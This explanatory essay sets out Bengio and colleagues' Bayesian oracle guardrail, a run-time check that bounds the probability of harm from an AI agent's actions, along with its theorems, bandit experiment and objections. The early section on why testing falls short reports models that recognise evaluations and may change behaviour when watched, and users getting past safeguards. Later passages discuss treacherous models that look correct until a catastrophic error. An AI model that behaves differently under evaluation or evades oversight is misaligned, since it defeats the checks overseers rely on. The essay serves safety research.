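# Bengio's Bayesian oracle argument for bounding the probability of AI harm

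## The problem and the argument in outline

The Bayesian oracle argument is a proposal for putting a mathematical upper bound on the probability that an AI system's next action will do harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, developed it in 2024 with six co-authors, and it was published as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The proposal places a checking system between an AI agent and the world. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the checker searches for a theory of the world that fits the observations so far and predicts that the action would be dangerous. If it finds one, it blocks the action. Bengio and his co-authors prove that the true risk is unlikely to exceed what such a cautious theory predicts, though the result depends heavily on their assumptions. The proofs assume an idealised "Bayesian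 oracle" that weighs every theory correctly, and they leave open the separate problem of building anything close to one.

### Why passing a test proves little

Developers currently judge whether a model is safe to release mostly by running benchmarks and hiring people to provoke it into misbehaving. Bengio thinks the law should require such tests, but he argues in the blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that they can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. He calls them "spot checks" because they estimate a system's general risk from a few special cases. After release, the system may face different kinds of cases, including some devised by inventive attackers.

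Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that Bengio co-wrote, point to ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests can support a number, they grant: if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But that holds only while the roads stay as they were, and human drivers may get more aggressive around such cars once they grow used to them. The authors would like AI to go the way of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers put up in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. (The comparison flatters the proposal a little. Engineers had plenty of fallen bridges to learn from, and nobody wants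 to learn about catastrophic AI that way.)

Unlike a bridge, an AI could also recognise a test and behave well for as long as it lasts. This possibility worries Bengio most. There is now strong evidence that models can at least recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked which were which. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best.

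A model that recognises a test may also act on that recognition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked its awareness of being tested to some concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction. In February 2026, Apollo Research recorded in its *Scheming research* listing that it had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The second International AI Safety Report,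 by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that dangerous capabilities could now go undetected in testing before release.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) complicate this in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in production, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, so these models were not changing their behavior to look good to the evaluator. Still, the gap is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict a model's behavior in production from its test scores.

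Bengio proposes asking at run-time whether a particular action in a particular situation is too risky, rather than whether the AI is safe in general. Nobody can check every possible input to a modern AI system in advance, but checking the current one is at least a problem of manageable size.

### Theories and their weights

In this argument, a *theory* is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations come about. It assigns a probability to every possible run of data and a probability of harm to each action. *Harm* is a yes-or-no event, written H = 1 when it occurs, and means any violation of the safety specification, the statement of what the AI must not bring about. The *true theory*, τ*, is the one that generates the data, and nobody knows which theory that is.

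What one can do is give each theory a weight. The *prior* is its weight before any data come in, and the *posterior* is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule links the two:

posterior weight of τ ∝ prior weight of τ × probability that τ gave to the data

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; one then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.) Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and both theories start with a probability of one half. Three tosses come up heads. The fair-coin theory gave that result a probability of 0.125 and the biased-coin theory gave it 0.512, so the posterior weights are about 20% for the fair coin and 80% for the biased one, which is not enough to rule out the fair coin.

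A *Bayesian oracle* is an idealised system that does this calculation for every theory it considers and also works out the probability of harm under each. A *guardrail* is a run-time check that uses those numbers to reject any action whose estimated risk exceeds a *veto threshold*, C.

Many theories can fit the same data equally well but lead to different predictions, which is a reason to keep more than one even though a single theory would take far less computation. For example, a barometer's needle falls when a storm is coming, and someone who had only watched the two could not tell from the pattern alone whether the needle causes the weather. The theory that it does and the theory that it doesn't lead to different predictions about what happens when somebody pushes the needle. Bengio argues in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that ordinary training methods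 tend to settle on one explanation and ignore the others, because nothing in their objective requires keeping them. The resulting system can be confidently wrong, possibly about something that matters for human survival.

### The committee

An imaginary panel of advisers illustrates the argument. The panel has to rule on a proposed action. Its members have all explained the past equally well, and one of them is right about the world, but nobody can tell which.

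Suppose nine of ten advisers put the chance of harm from an action at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 60%. A majority vote would approve the action. So would a rule that vetoes actions when the average estimate exceeds 10%, because the average here is 6.9%. If the tenth adviser is right, the approved action is more likely than not to do harm. Bengio raised the same worry in a seminar, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, where he asked what can go wrong with a perfect posterior if the true theory is "a minority voice" on harm.

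If the panel goes by its most worried member, it uses an estimate of 60%. The right adviser cannot have given a higher estimate, so 60% is a safe upper limit even if the panel doesn't know which adviser is right.

A guardrail that always relied on the theory predicting the most harm would forbid every action, including doing nothing. If the set of theories is broad enough, some theory in it will predict disaster for any given action, such as one on which watering the office plants starts a war. The approach therefore works only if something limits which theories count, and that limit has to depend on the data.

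Bengio and colleagues prove a bound for each of two remedies. The first is to multiply each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability it gives, then use the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. A theory with a weight of one in a billion that treats harm as certain scores 0.000000001. The tenth adviser, with a weight of 10% and an estimate of 60%, has the largest product, 0.06, so the guardrail uses 60%. The second remedy is to drop theories whose weight is too low and use the highest harm probability among those that remain.

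### The premises

Without the advisers, the argument runs as follows.

1. The true theory is among those under consideration, with a prior weight above zero.
2. The data keep the true theory plausible, so that its posterior weight never falls too low for the guardrail to consult it.
3. For any proposed action, each theory gives a probability of harm.
4. Therefore the highest harm probability among the plausible theories is at least as high as the true one.

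The last step is almost trivial, since the largest number in a set can't be smaller than any other number in it. Anyone who disputes the conclusion therefore has to dispute a premise.

The first premise, *realizability*, is an unproved assumption about the oracle's set of theories. In the February post, Bengio defends it by allowing any computer program, of any size, to count as a theory, with shorter programs getting more prior weight (in proportion to 2<sup>−L</sup> for a description of length L). The set should then include a correct explanation, or at least the best one that a human could conceive. That qualification weakens the defence considerably, because the best theory a human could conceive may still be false, and a false theory's estimate of harm gives no upper bound on the true theory's estimate.

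The second premise, that the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, can fail. The post treats it as true by definition because the correct hypothesis is the best possible account of the data. But a fair coin sometimes comes up heads ten times in a row, and after such a run the fair-coin theory in the example above would have a weight of about 1%. The later theorem for changing data therefore holds only with high probability, leaving a small *failure probability* (δ) that the user accepts in advance. Bengio also assumes that the data are genuine and not consistently erroneous. The failure probability allows for bad luck but not for a systematic error in the records, which could push the posterior towards a completely wrong conclusion.

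The third premise is stronger than it looks, because it requires every theory to include an account of what counts as harm. Bengio would have people state in ordinary language what they care about, perhaps through a democratic process, and have the AI consider all the plausible interpretations. He does not want people to label examples of harm instead, because a system could too easily overfit them.

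Even if every premise holds, an action that passes the check can still do harm. The conclusion is only that its probability of doing so was low.

### From a rule to a paper

In a post published on 26 February 2024, Bengio proposed that an AI should not take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that the action would cause a major harm, such as people's deaths. More precisely, the system searches for a theory whose posterior weight, multiplied by the probability of harm under that theory, exceeds some threshold. If it finds one, it rejects the action.

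If the search finds no theory whose posterior weight multiplied by its probability of harm reaches the threshold, then the true theory's product is below the threshold too. The true probability of harm is therefore at most the threshold divided by the true theory's posterior weight. With a threshold of 0.001 and a weight of 5%, the risk is at most 2%. With a weight of 0.05%, the bound is 200%, which rules out nothing. The bound's usefulness depends on the true theory's weight, which nobody can look up because nobody knows which theory is true.

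The full paper addresses this gap by proving a limit on how far the weight on the true hypothesis is likely to fall. Bengio and six co-authors posted it as a preprint on 9 August 2024, and Bengio's blog post about it followed on 29 August. The work appeared in the journal *Superintelligence – Robotics – Safety & Alignment* in March 2025 and at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence that July. Bengio's programme has since moved on to what he calls Scientist AI, for which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee.

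### Guaranteed safe AI

The proposal belongs to a family that Dalrymple and colleagues named "guaranteed safe AI" in May 2024, and they list Bengio's work among its central examples. Such a system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows, by a proof or a bound on probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In Bengio's version, the weighted collection of theories serves as the world model, the harm event H encodes the specification, and the guardrail acts as the verifier for each action.

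Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom, and hold that a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. An exact Bayesian oracle would come close to that, though its bound can fail with probability δ. A neural network that only approximates the oracle would offer a weaker guarantee, but the framework also allows an estimated bound that converges to a correct one as computing power grows.

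A sceptic might object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Bengio and his co-authors reply that the most alarming scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out intricate plans, and if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, then a sufficiently accurate world model is possible. This reply has some force, but it shows only that such a model could exist, not that people will have one they can inspect before they need it.

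Some researchers in this family want formal verification, in which a computer checks mathematically that a system can never break its specification. Matt MacDermott, one of the paper's seven authors, told fellow alignment researchers that the aim here is more modest, "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Operators of nuclear plants write them for their regulators. In a safety case, a theorem can show that the bound follows from the premises, but the premises need separate support.

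## The two bounds and why they hold

Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for data from a distribution that never changes, and another for data that may depend on everything that came before. The first is sure to hold eventually, but nobody can tell when it starts to. The second holds from the first observation onward, except with the failure probability δ. Both assume that the true theory has a prior weight above zero, and that one could list the theories one by one, as one can with computer programs. (The list may be infinite.)

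### Data from a fixed distribution

Proposition 3.1 covers i.i.d. data, such as tosses of a single coin, where each toss is independent of the others and the coin never changes. If no two theories give the same probabilities to the observations, then with probability one the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate. The true theory therefore outweighs every other theory after some number of observations, N, and continues to do so from then on.

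This follows from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) explains that if the true theory is drawn at random from the prior, and the data are i.i.d. draws from that theory, then the posterior will concentrate on the true theory with probability one. The theorem allows for exceptions, as long as their combined prior weight is zero, and critics have complained that this allows too many. Someone who put all the prior weight on one wrong theory would satisfy the theorem but never learn anything.

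Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. The exceptions have a total weight of zero, so the true theory can't be one of them. This argument fails when the theories form a continuum. If a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior over that range gives each exact bias a weight of zero, so Doob's theorem guarantees nothing about any particular bias.

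Proposition 3.3 turns this into a bound on harm. The cautious theory here is the one with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and after N observations it gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. The proof takes one line. Let w and h be the weight and harm probability of the true theory, and let w′ and h′ be those of the cautious theory. Then

w × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w × h

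The first inequality holds because no theory outweighs the true one by this point, and the second holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing both ends by w gives the bound, h′ ≥ h.

The same N works for every action, since it depends only on the weights. The proposition gives no way to find N, which can differ from one run of data to the next. It also gives no rate at which the odds in favour of the true theory grow. That rate depends on how much the other theories' predictions differ from the true theory's. If a coin is fair and the only rival theory is that it lands heads 80% of the time, the odds in favour of the fair coin typically grow by a factor of about 1.25 per toss. If the rival theory is that it lands heads 51% of the time, the factor is about 1.0002, and reaching the same confidence takes more than a thousand times as many tosses. Bengio and colleagues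 note that one could derive a rate from further assumptions about the theories, but they don't make those assumptions.

The condition that no two theories agree on all the observations also matters, because data can never shift weight between theories that give identical probabilities to everything anyone could observe and differ only about harm. Suppose the true theory has 20% of the weight and puts the chance of harm at 10%, while the other has 80% and puts it at 5%. Multiplying each theory's weight by its chance of harm gives 0.02 and 0.04, so the rule will use the false theory's 5% however much data comes in.

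### Data that depend on the past

An AI agent's actions depend on what it has learned and affect what it observes next, so its observations are not much like independent coin tosses. Bengio calls this case "more ambitious but more realistic". Here a theory gives probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so the chance of the next one can depend on all the earlier ones. The theories no longer need to be distinct.

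The true theory might now never have the largest weight, but one can still prove that its weight, w, is unlikely to fall very far. The proof uses W = 1/w, which rises whenever w falls. W does not grow in expectation (Lemma 4.1).

For example, if the fair coin and the 80%-heads coin each have a weight of one half, and the coin being tossed is in fact fair, W starts at 2. If the next toss is heads, the fair coin's weight drops to about 38% and W rises to 2.6. If it is tails, the weight rises to about 71% and W falls to 1.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average value of W after the toss is 2, the same as before it.

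The general proof is the same calculation with more theories. Let w<sub>j</sub> be the current weight of theory j and p<sub>j</sub>(z) the probability it gives to the next observation being z, and write w and p(z) for the true theory. By Bayes' rule, after observing z,

new W = (sum over all theories of w<sub>j</sub> × p<sub>j</sub>(z)) / (w × p(z))

The expected value of the new W is the sum, over every possible z, of its value after z times p(z), the real chance of z. The p(z) cancels. Each theory's probabilities sum to one, and so do the weights, which leaves 1/w, the old value of W. Observations that the true theory rules out drop out of the sum, which can only lower the average. W is therefore a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value.

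*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the next step, Ville's inequality, to the work of Jean Ville in 1939. Under this inequality, a supermartingale that never goes below zero has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) presents it as a sequential counterpart to Markov's inequality, which limits the chance of a high value at a single moment. Ville's inequality is very useful for a guardrail because a 5% limit on the chance of failure covers the whole run. If each of a million checks had its own 5% chance of failure, at least one would almost certainly fail.

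Bengio and colleagues explain the inequality by treating W as the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the true theory's prior weight is one third, the share starts at 3. Someone buys it and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 60, twenty times the starting price. If the chance of reaching 60 were above 5%, the plan would bring in more than 3 on average, even if the share were worthless in every other case. Since an expected profit is impossible, the chance must be 5% or less.

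When W is high, the true theory's weight is low, so the inequality also gives a lower bound on that weight (Proposition 4.2). With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. For example, if the prior weight is 1% and δ is 5%, the lower bound is 0.05%. This probability is taken over the data sequences that the true theory might generate, and is not a degree of belief about the one sequence the user has observed.

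An example in the paper shows that this floor can't be much higher without further assumptions. Suppose the first observation is 0 or 1. The true theory gives 1 a probability of 10%, and its only rival gives it 100%. Both theories treat every later observation as a fair coin toss. The true theory starts with a weight of 1%. If the first observation is 1, which has a 10% chance of happening, its weight drops to about 0.1%, which is δ times the prior for a δ of 10%. It stays there forever because no later observation favours either theory. The example also shows why Proposition 3.1 needs i.i.d. data, since here the true theory still has far less weight than its rival after infinite data.

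### From a floor to a bound on harm

The simplest way to use the floor is Proposition 4.3. It takes the bound from Bengio's February 2024 post, puts the largest product in place of the threshold, and divides by the floor instead of the true theory's unknown posterior weight:

true harm probability ≤ largest product / (δ × prior weight of the true theory)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at all times. But the floor can be so low that the bound comes out far above 100%.

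Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 do better by limiting which theories the guardrail consults. Theories are ranked by posterior weight, heaviest first. A theory belongs to the *consulted set* if its weight is at least α, the inclusion level, times the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. A lower α lets in more theories.

Going down the list, the weights shrink while the running total grows, so one can stop at the first theory that fails. The heaviest theory always qualifies, so the set is never empty. At most 1/α theories can qualify. The tenth theory, for example, can't hold more than a tenth of the running total, because each of the nine above it weighs at least as much. With α at 0.1, the guardrail consults at most ten theories, even if the full list is infinite.

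By Proposition 4.4, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the consulted set at all times. This holds because, with that probability, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior, and so stays above α. The running total never exceeds 1, so the true theory's weight also stays above α times that total, which keeps the theory in the set. It follows that, with the same probability, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one for every action and at all times simultaneously (Proposition 4.5).

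This bound always equals a harm probability that some theory gives, so it can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues regard it as much stronger than Proposition 4.3. They also warn that the consulted set would be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone, which matters to anyone who wants to use a neural network for the approximation.

### Where the consulted set comes from

The set and the proof that it contains the truth come from work on imitation by Michael Cohen, a coauthor of Bengio's paper, with Hutter and Nanda. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an AI that learns to copy a demonstrator in a world that never resets, so it can't start again after a mistake. The AI keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, chosen by the same ranking rule. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to the demonstrator choosing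 it. Because the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks the demonstrator what to do.

Their Theorem 2 shows that the true model is in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − α/prior. In the first version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues call their Proposition 4.4 "essentially identical" to this theorem, in a simpler setting. Because Bengio and colleagues use the set to bound the probability of harm, they take the highest probability in it instead of the lowest.

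Cohen and colleagues also tested their imitator on a toy problem, recommending restaurants to fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models of the demonstrator and an α of 10<sup>−14</sup>. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it queried the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Cohen and colleagues proved that these queries become rare as the imitator learns. Bengio and colleagues have no similar proof that their guardrail will stop rejecting safe actions, and they list this as an open problem.

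The condition for Proposition 4.4 includes the prior weight of the true theory, which is awkward because the user has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes a related statistical method that avoids this problem. It uses the same fact about inverse posteriors to estimate, for example, how many balls in an urn are green, and it lets the analyst look at the results after every draw. The method keeps every theory whose posterior weight is more than δ times its own prior weight. The resulting set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever that theory's prior weight was.

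It would probably make a poor guardrail, though, because a far-fetched theory with a prior weight of one in a billion would stay in the set until the data counted against it. If the list of theories were broad enough, the guardrail would again consult the theory that watering the office plants starts a war. The ranking rule drops such theories because their weight is too low, which is why it needs an assumption about how low the true theory's weight can be.

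### A worked example

Suppose three theories, A, B and C, each have a prior weight of one third. The data so far favour A, but C predicts that the proposed action is very dangerous.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Product | Weight ÷ running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

The average harm probability, weighted by the posterior, is 0.057, so a guardrail that used the average with a veto threshold of 10% would allow the action. The i.i.d. rule of Proposition 3.3 picks C, which has the largest product, and uses 0.90.

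The result of the set rule depends on α. At α = 0.1, C does not qualify, so the rule uses B's harm probability of 0.02, the highest remaining. At α = 0.04, all three theories qualify and the rule uses 0.90. The theorem covers α = 0.04 if the user accepts a δ of 0.15, because 0.15 times one third is 0.05, which is above 0.04. To cover α = 0.1, δ would have to be above 0.3. The guarantee could then fail more than 30% of the time, which few people would accept for safety.

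Proposition 4.3 divides the largest product, 0.045, by δ times one third. At δ = 0.15 the result is 0.90, the same as the set rule's. At δ = 0.05 it is 2.7, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The set rule still gives 0.90 at δ = 0.05, though it needs an α below about 0.017.

Now lower C's harm probability from 0.90 to 0.10 and leave everything else as it was.

| Rule | Estimate when C gives 0.90 | Estimate when C gives 0.10 |
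|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| i.i.d. rule (Proposition 3.3) | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Set rule, α = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Set rule, α = 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Proposition 4.3, δ = 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Proposition 4.3, δ = 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.42 |

C's product is now only 0.005, so the i.i.d. rule picks A and uses 0.01. That estimate is lower than the plain average and, if C is the true theory, ten times too low. This doesn't contradict Proposition 3.3, which applies only after N observations. If C is true, that point hasn't been reached, because C still has the lowest weight. But the user can't tell this from the weights, which would look the same if A were true and N had passed long ago.

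The i.i.d. rule can recover before C has the largest weight. If more data moved the weights to 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, C would have the largest product and the rule would use 0.10. The set rule at α = 0.04 gives the right answer even before then. Its guarantee allows for failure, but by Proposition 4.2, if C were true, the chance that its weight would ever fall as low as 0.05 is at most 15%.

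## The experiment and the objections to the bounds

Bengio and colleagues tested their two rules on a game small enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly. The game is a ten-armed *bandit* that can explode. In a bandit, a standard test problem named after slot machines, a player repeatedly picks one of several arms and collects a random reward.

The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but not the reward vector, a list of ten zeros and ones that determines which features count toward the reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each one is a theory. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and every pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The computer picks new features and a new reward vector at random for each episode, which lasts up to 25 pulls. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 theories, updates the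 weights after each reward, and tends to pick the arms it expects to give high rewards.

The bandit explodes, ending the episode, whenever a single reward exceeds the average reward expected from the best arm, which is roughly 4. An arm with a mean reward of 4 therefore sets off an explosion on about half of its pulls, and an arm with a mean reward of 2 on about one in fifty. The rule mimics situations where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

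The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at each setting: the i.i.d. rule, the set rule, the averaging rule, and one with access to the hidden list. Each blocks any arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above the veto threshold C. If a guardrail blocks all ten arms, the episode ends.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Near zero at low C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally above the averaging rule at higher C |
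| Averaging rule | None at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally below the cheating guardrail at higher C |
| Set rule, α near 0 | Few, even at higher C | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
| Set rule, middling α | Close to the averaging rule, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Close to the averaging rule, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
| Set rule, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths cut too many episodes short |
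| i.i.d. rule | Few | Low |

A low α blocks so much because all the theories have equal weight before the first pull, and with α below 1/1,024 the set rule uses all of them, including the theory that every feature pays. Under that theory, an arm with five features pays 5 on average and explodes on most pulls. The i.i.d. rule starts from the same theory, because when the weights are equal, the product of weight and harm probability is largest for the theory that gives harm the highest probability. With α at 1, the set rule uses only the theory with the most weight, so harm predicted by the others has no effect.

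In a second test, the agent pulled arms at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, while the experimenters checked how often the set rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. At larger values of α, it was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But with 1,024 equally weighted theories, the guaranteed frequency falls to zero once α reaches about 0.001, so exceeding it isn't hard. The high success rate also came from the less dangerous arms, where a mistake matters least. For arms whose true risk was 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

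The results are consistent with the theorems and show a steep trade-off between safety and usefulness. They give no evidence that the set rule works better in practice than plain averaging. But the test suits averaging unusually well, because the computer draws the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior. A theory with 10% of the weight is therefore true 10% of the time, and the averaged estimates are correct on average across episodes. The case for caution is strongest when nobody can trust the prior that far, and the experiment doesn't test that case. It also builds in two of the argument's most doubtful premises, since the true theory is always among the 1,024 and the reward always reveals whether harm occurred.

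### How small α has to be

The theorem covers the bandit with a failure probability of 5% only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α that low, the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

A list of 1,024 theories is also tiny. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down starts with a weight of about 10<sup>−30</sup>, and α has to be below about 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup>. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and a complete account of the world would presumably need more.

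Since nobody knows how long the true theory is, anyone choosing α has to guess. For their imitator, Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but admit they can offer no general guidance on estimating that weight. Guessing low is safe, but it raises their limit on how often the imitator asks for help. The limit grows with 1/α³, so an α ten times lower raises it a thousandfold.

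The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this objection in 2021, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitation work. He guessed that the true model's prior weight was below 2 to the power of −10<sup>14</sup>, and described a case where the number of requests for help has to grow in proportion to one over that weight. If there are a million models and each wrong one raises a false alarm at a different decision, the imitator has to ask about all million decisions, because it can't tell a false alarm from a real one.

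Cohen conceded the point and added that the limit he had proved was even worse. But he found the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world, because most wrong models fail early. He argued that a paragraph of ordinary text would contradict the predictions of at least half of the models that had outweighed the truth.

A partial remedy is therefore to collect data before relying on the guardrail and use the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the weight is on theories that confidently predict the wrong thing, one observation nearly doubles the true theory's weight. A hundred such observations would make up for a hundred bits. But early data can't remove a theory that matches the truth until an error would be catastrophic. Christiano saw a significant chance that such treacherous models together outweigh the true one by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup> or more, in which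 case collecting data first would not help nearly enough.

### False alarms that data cannot remove

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful.

A false theory can match the true one except for predicting that pressing a certain blue button kills everyone. Until somebody presses the button, the two theories predict the same observations, so the ratio between their weights doesn't change. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, the false theory keeps about a millionth of the true theory's weight for as long as the button goes unpressed. A guardrail with α at 0.1 would exclude the false theory. Once the true theory has most of the weight, a guardrail with α at 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup> would include it, along with every other untested exception that fits into about 100 bits.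 So the low α that keeps the true theory in the set keeps these false ones in too. The guardrail then blocks the button, which prevents the test that could rule out the false theory.

The suggested remedy for this overcaution is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The idea comes from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which puts such overcaution to use. Their agent learns from rewards and judges each plan by the worst result that any of its most plausible world models predicts. For any event that hasn't happened yet and that a program can recognise with little enough computation, one of the agent's models predicts that the reward will be zero forever after the event. A sufficiently pessimistic agent takes that model into account, so it probably won't be the first to cause the event, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

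When every option looks worthless, or when the mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor choose. The mentor can be a human or a policy that people already know to be safe. Once the mentor has pressed the blue button and the rewards have continued, the model with the exception is ruled out, and the agent may press the button too.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also get more reward than the mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

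Their proof doesn't show how long any of this takes. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a rate for a simpler agent. This agent believes it could suffer a loss far worse than any reward it actually receives, so a steady run of good rewards makes it averse to anything new. It defers to a mentor whenever its expected value drops below a fixed level, and also at random, with a probability that has shrunk to 1% by the millionth step. The share of steps on which it does significantly worse than the best mentor shrinks toward zero over time.

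Both results still require the true environment to have some prior weight. They also concern agents that choose their own actions. For a guardrail, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor only as a plausible approach and don't prove a theorem. A mentor would probably help most with actions that a trusted person is able and willing to try first, which excludes much of what people might want a very capable AI to do.

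### Small risks add up

The veto threshold applies to one action at a time. If each action carries a 10% risk of disaster, an agent that takes 25 actions has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>) of at least one disaster. Bengio and colleagues give this figure in a footnote to explain why many agents can still die at C = 0.1 even when the guardrail has access to the truth.

To keep the total risk under 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.0004 over 25 actions and about 10<sup>−8</sup> over a million. The risk that the guardrail allows on each action adds up, but the failure probability δ doesn't, because it covers the whole run. One could give the agent a total risk budget and subtract each estimate from it, but the cautious estimates tend to be too high, so an agent doing nothing dangerous could still exhaust its budget quickly.

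### When the true theory is missing

An example in the appendix by Bengio and colleagues shows what can happen when the true theory isn't among those the system considers. Suppose a system considers only two theories about a coin, that it lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands heads 20% of the time, and gives them equal weight. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by four, and each tail divides them by four, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. With a fair coin, that lead wanders without limit in both directions, so the system keeps alternating forever between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

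After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for either side is common and corresponds to odds of about 10<sup>60</sup> to one against the losing theory. If only that theory predicts that an action is dangerous, even a guardrail with α set to 10<sup>−32</sup> would discard the warning.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note on the forum LessWrong, objects mainly to the assumption of realizability, which is that the system's theories include an adequate model of the world. The site automatically rejected the note under its rule against text written with language models, but the argument still deserves an answer. According to the note, the reasoning is circular because knowing that the bound applies requires checking this assumption, and a system with a verified, adequate model of the world is roughly what the bound was supposed to deliver.

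This seems to me to run together two things, having the true theory on the list and knowing which theory it is.

Realizability requires the true theory to be on the list, but nobody has to know which theory it is. If the list includes every computer program, the premise is only that some program describes the world. Cohen and Hutter consider a class about that broad large enough to make the assumption "innocuous". But a longer list leaves less prior weight for the true theory, so α has to be lower. Lengthening the list therefore makes realizability more believable but increases overcaution.

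The note also overstates the effect of misspecification, the absence of the true theory from the list, in claiming that it voids the guarantee entirely and leaves no approximately correct fallback. For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues remark that one can replace the missing true theory with the theories closest to it. The closest theories are those with the lowest relative entropy, a measure of how much worse a theory predicts the data, on average, than the truth does. Their combined weight then tends to 1.

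Convergence still holds, but it doesn't bound the true risk. The closest theory is the one that best predicts the observations, and it can be badly wrong about harm. If the true risk of an action is 30% and the closest theory puts it at 1%, a guardrail with a threshold of 10% will eventually approve the action with great confidence. Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the system settles on one theory. In the coin example, the two wrong theories are equally close to the truth, so their combined weight is 1 from the first toss, but the system still swings between them.

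Bengio and colleagues hope to relax the premise by deriving bounds from partial explanations, much as people consider what could go wrong without first having a theory of everything. They leave this as an open problem. In their 2026 safety case, they instead give a guarantee relative to the posterior, and they accept that the posterior may be wrong.

### Theories that form a continuum

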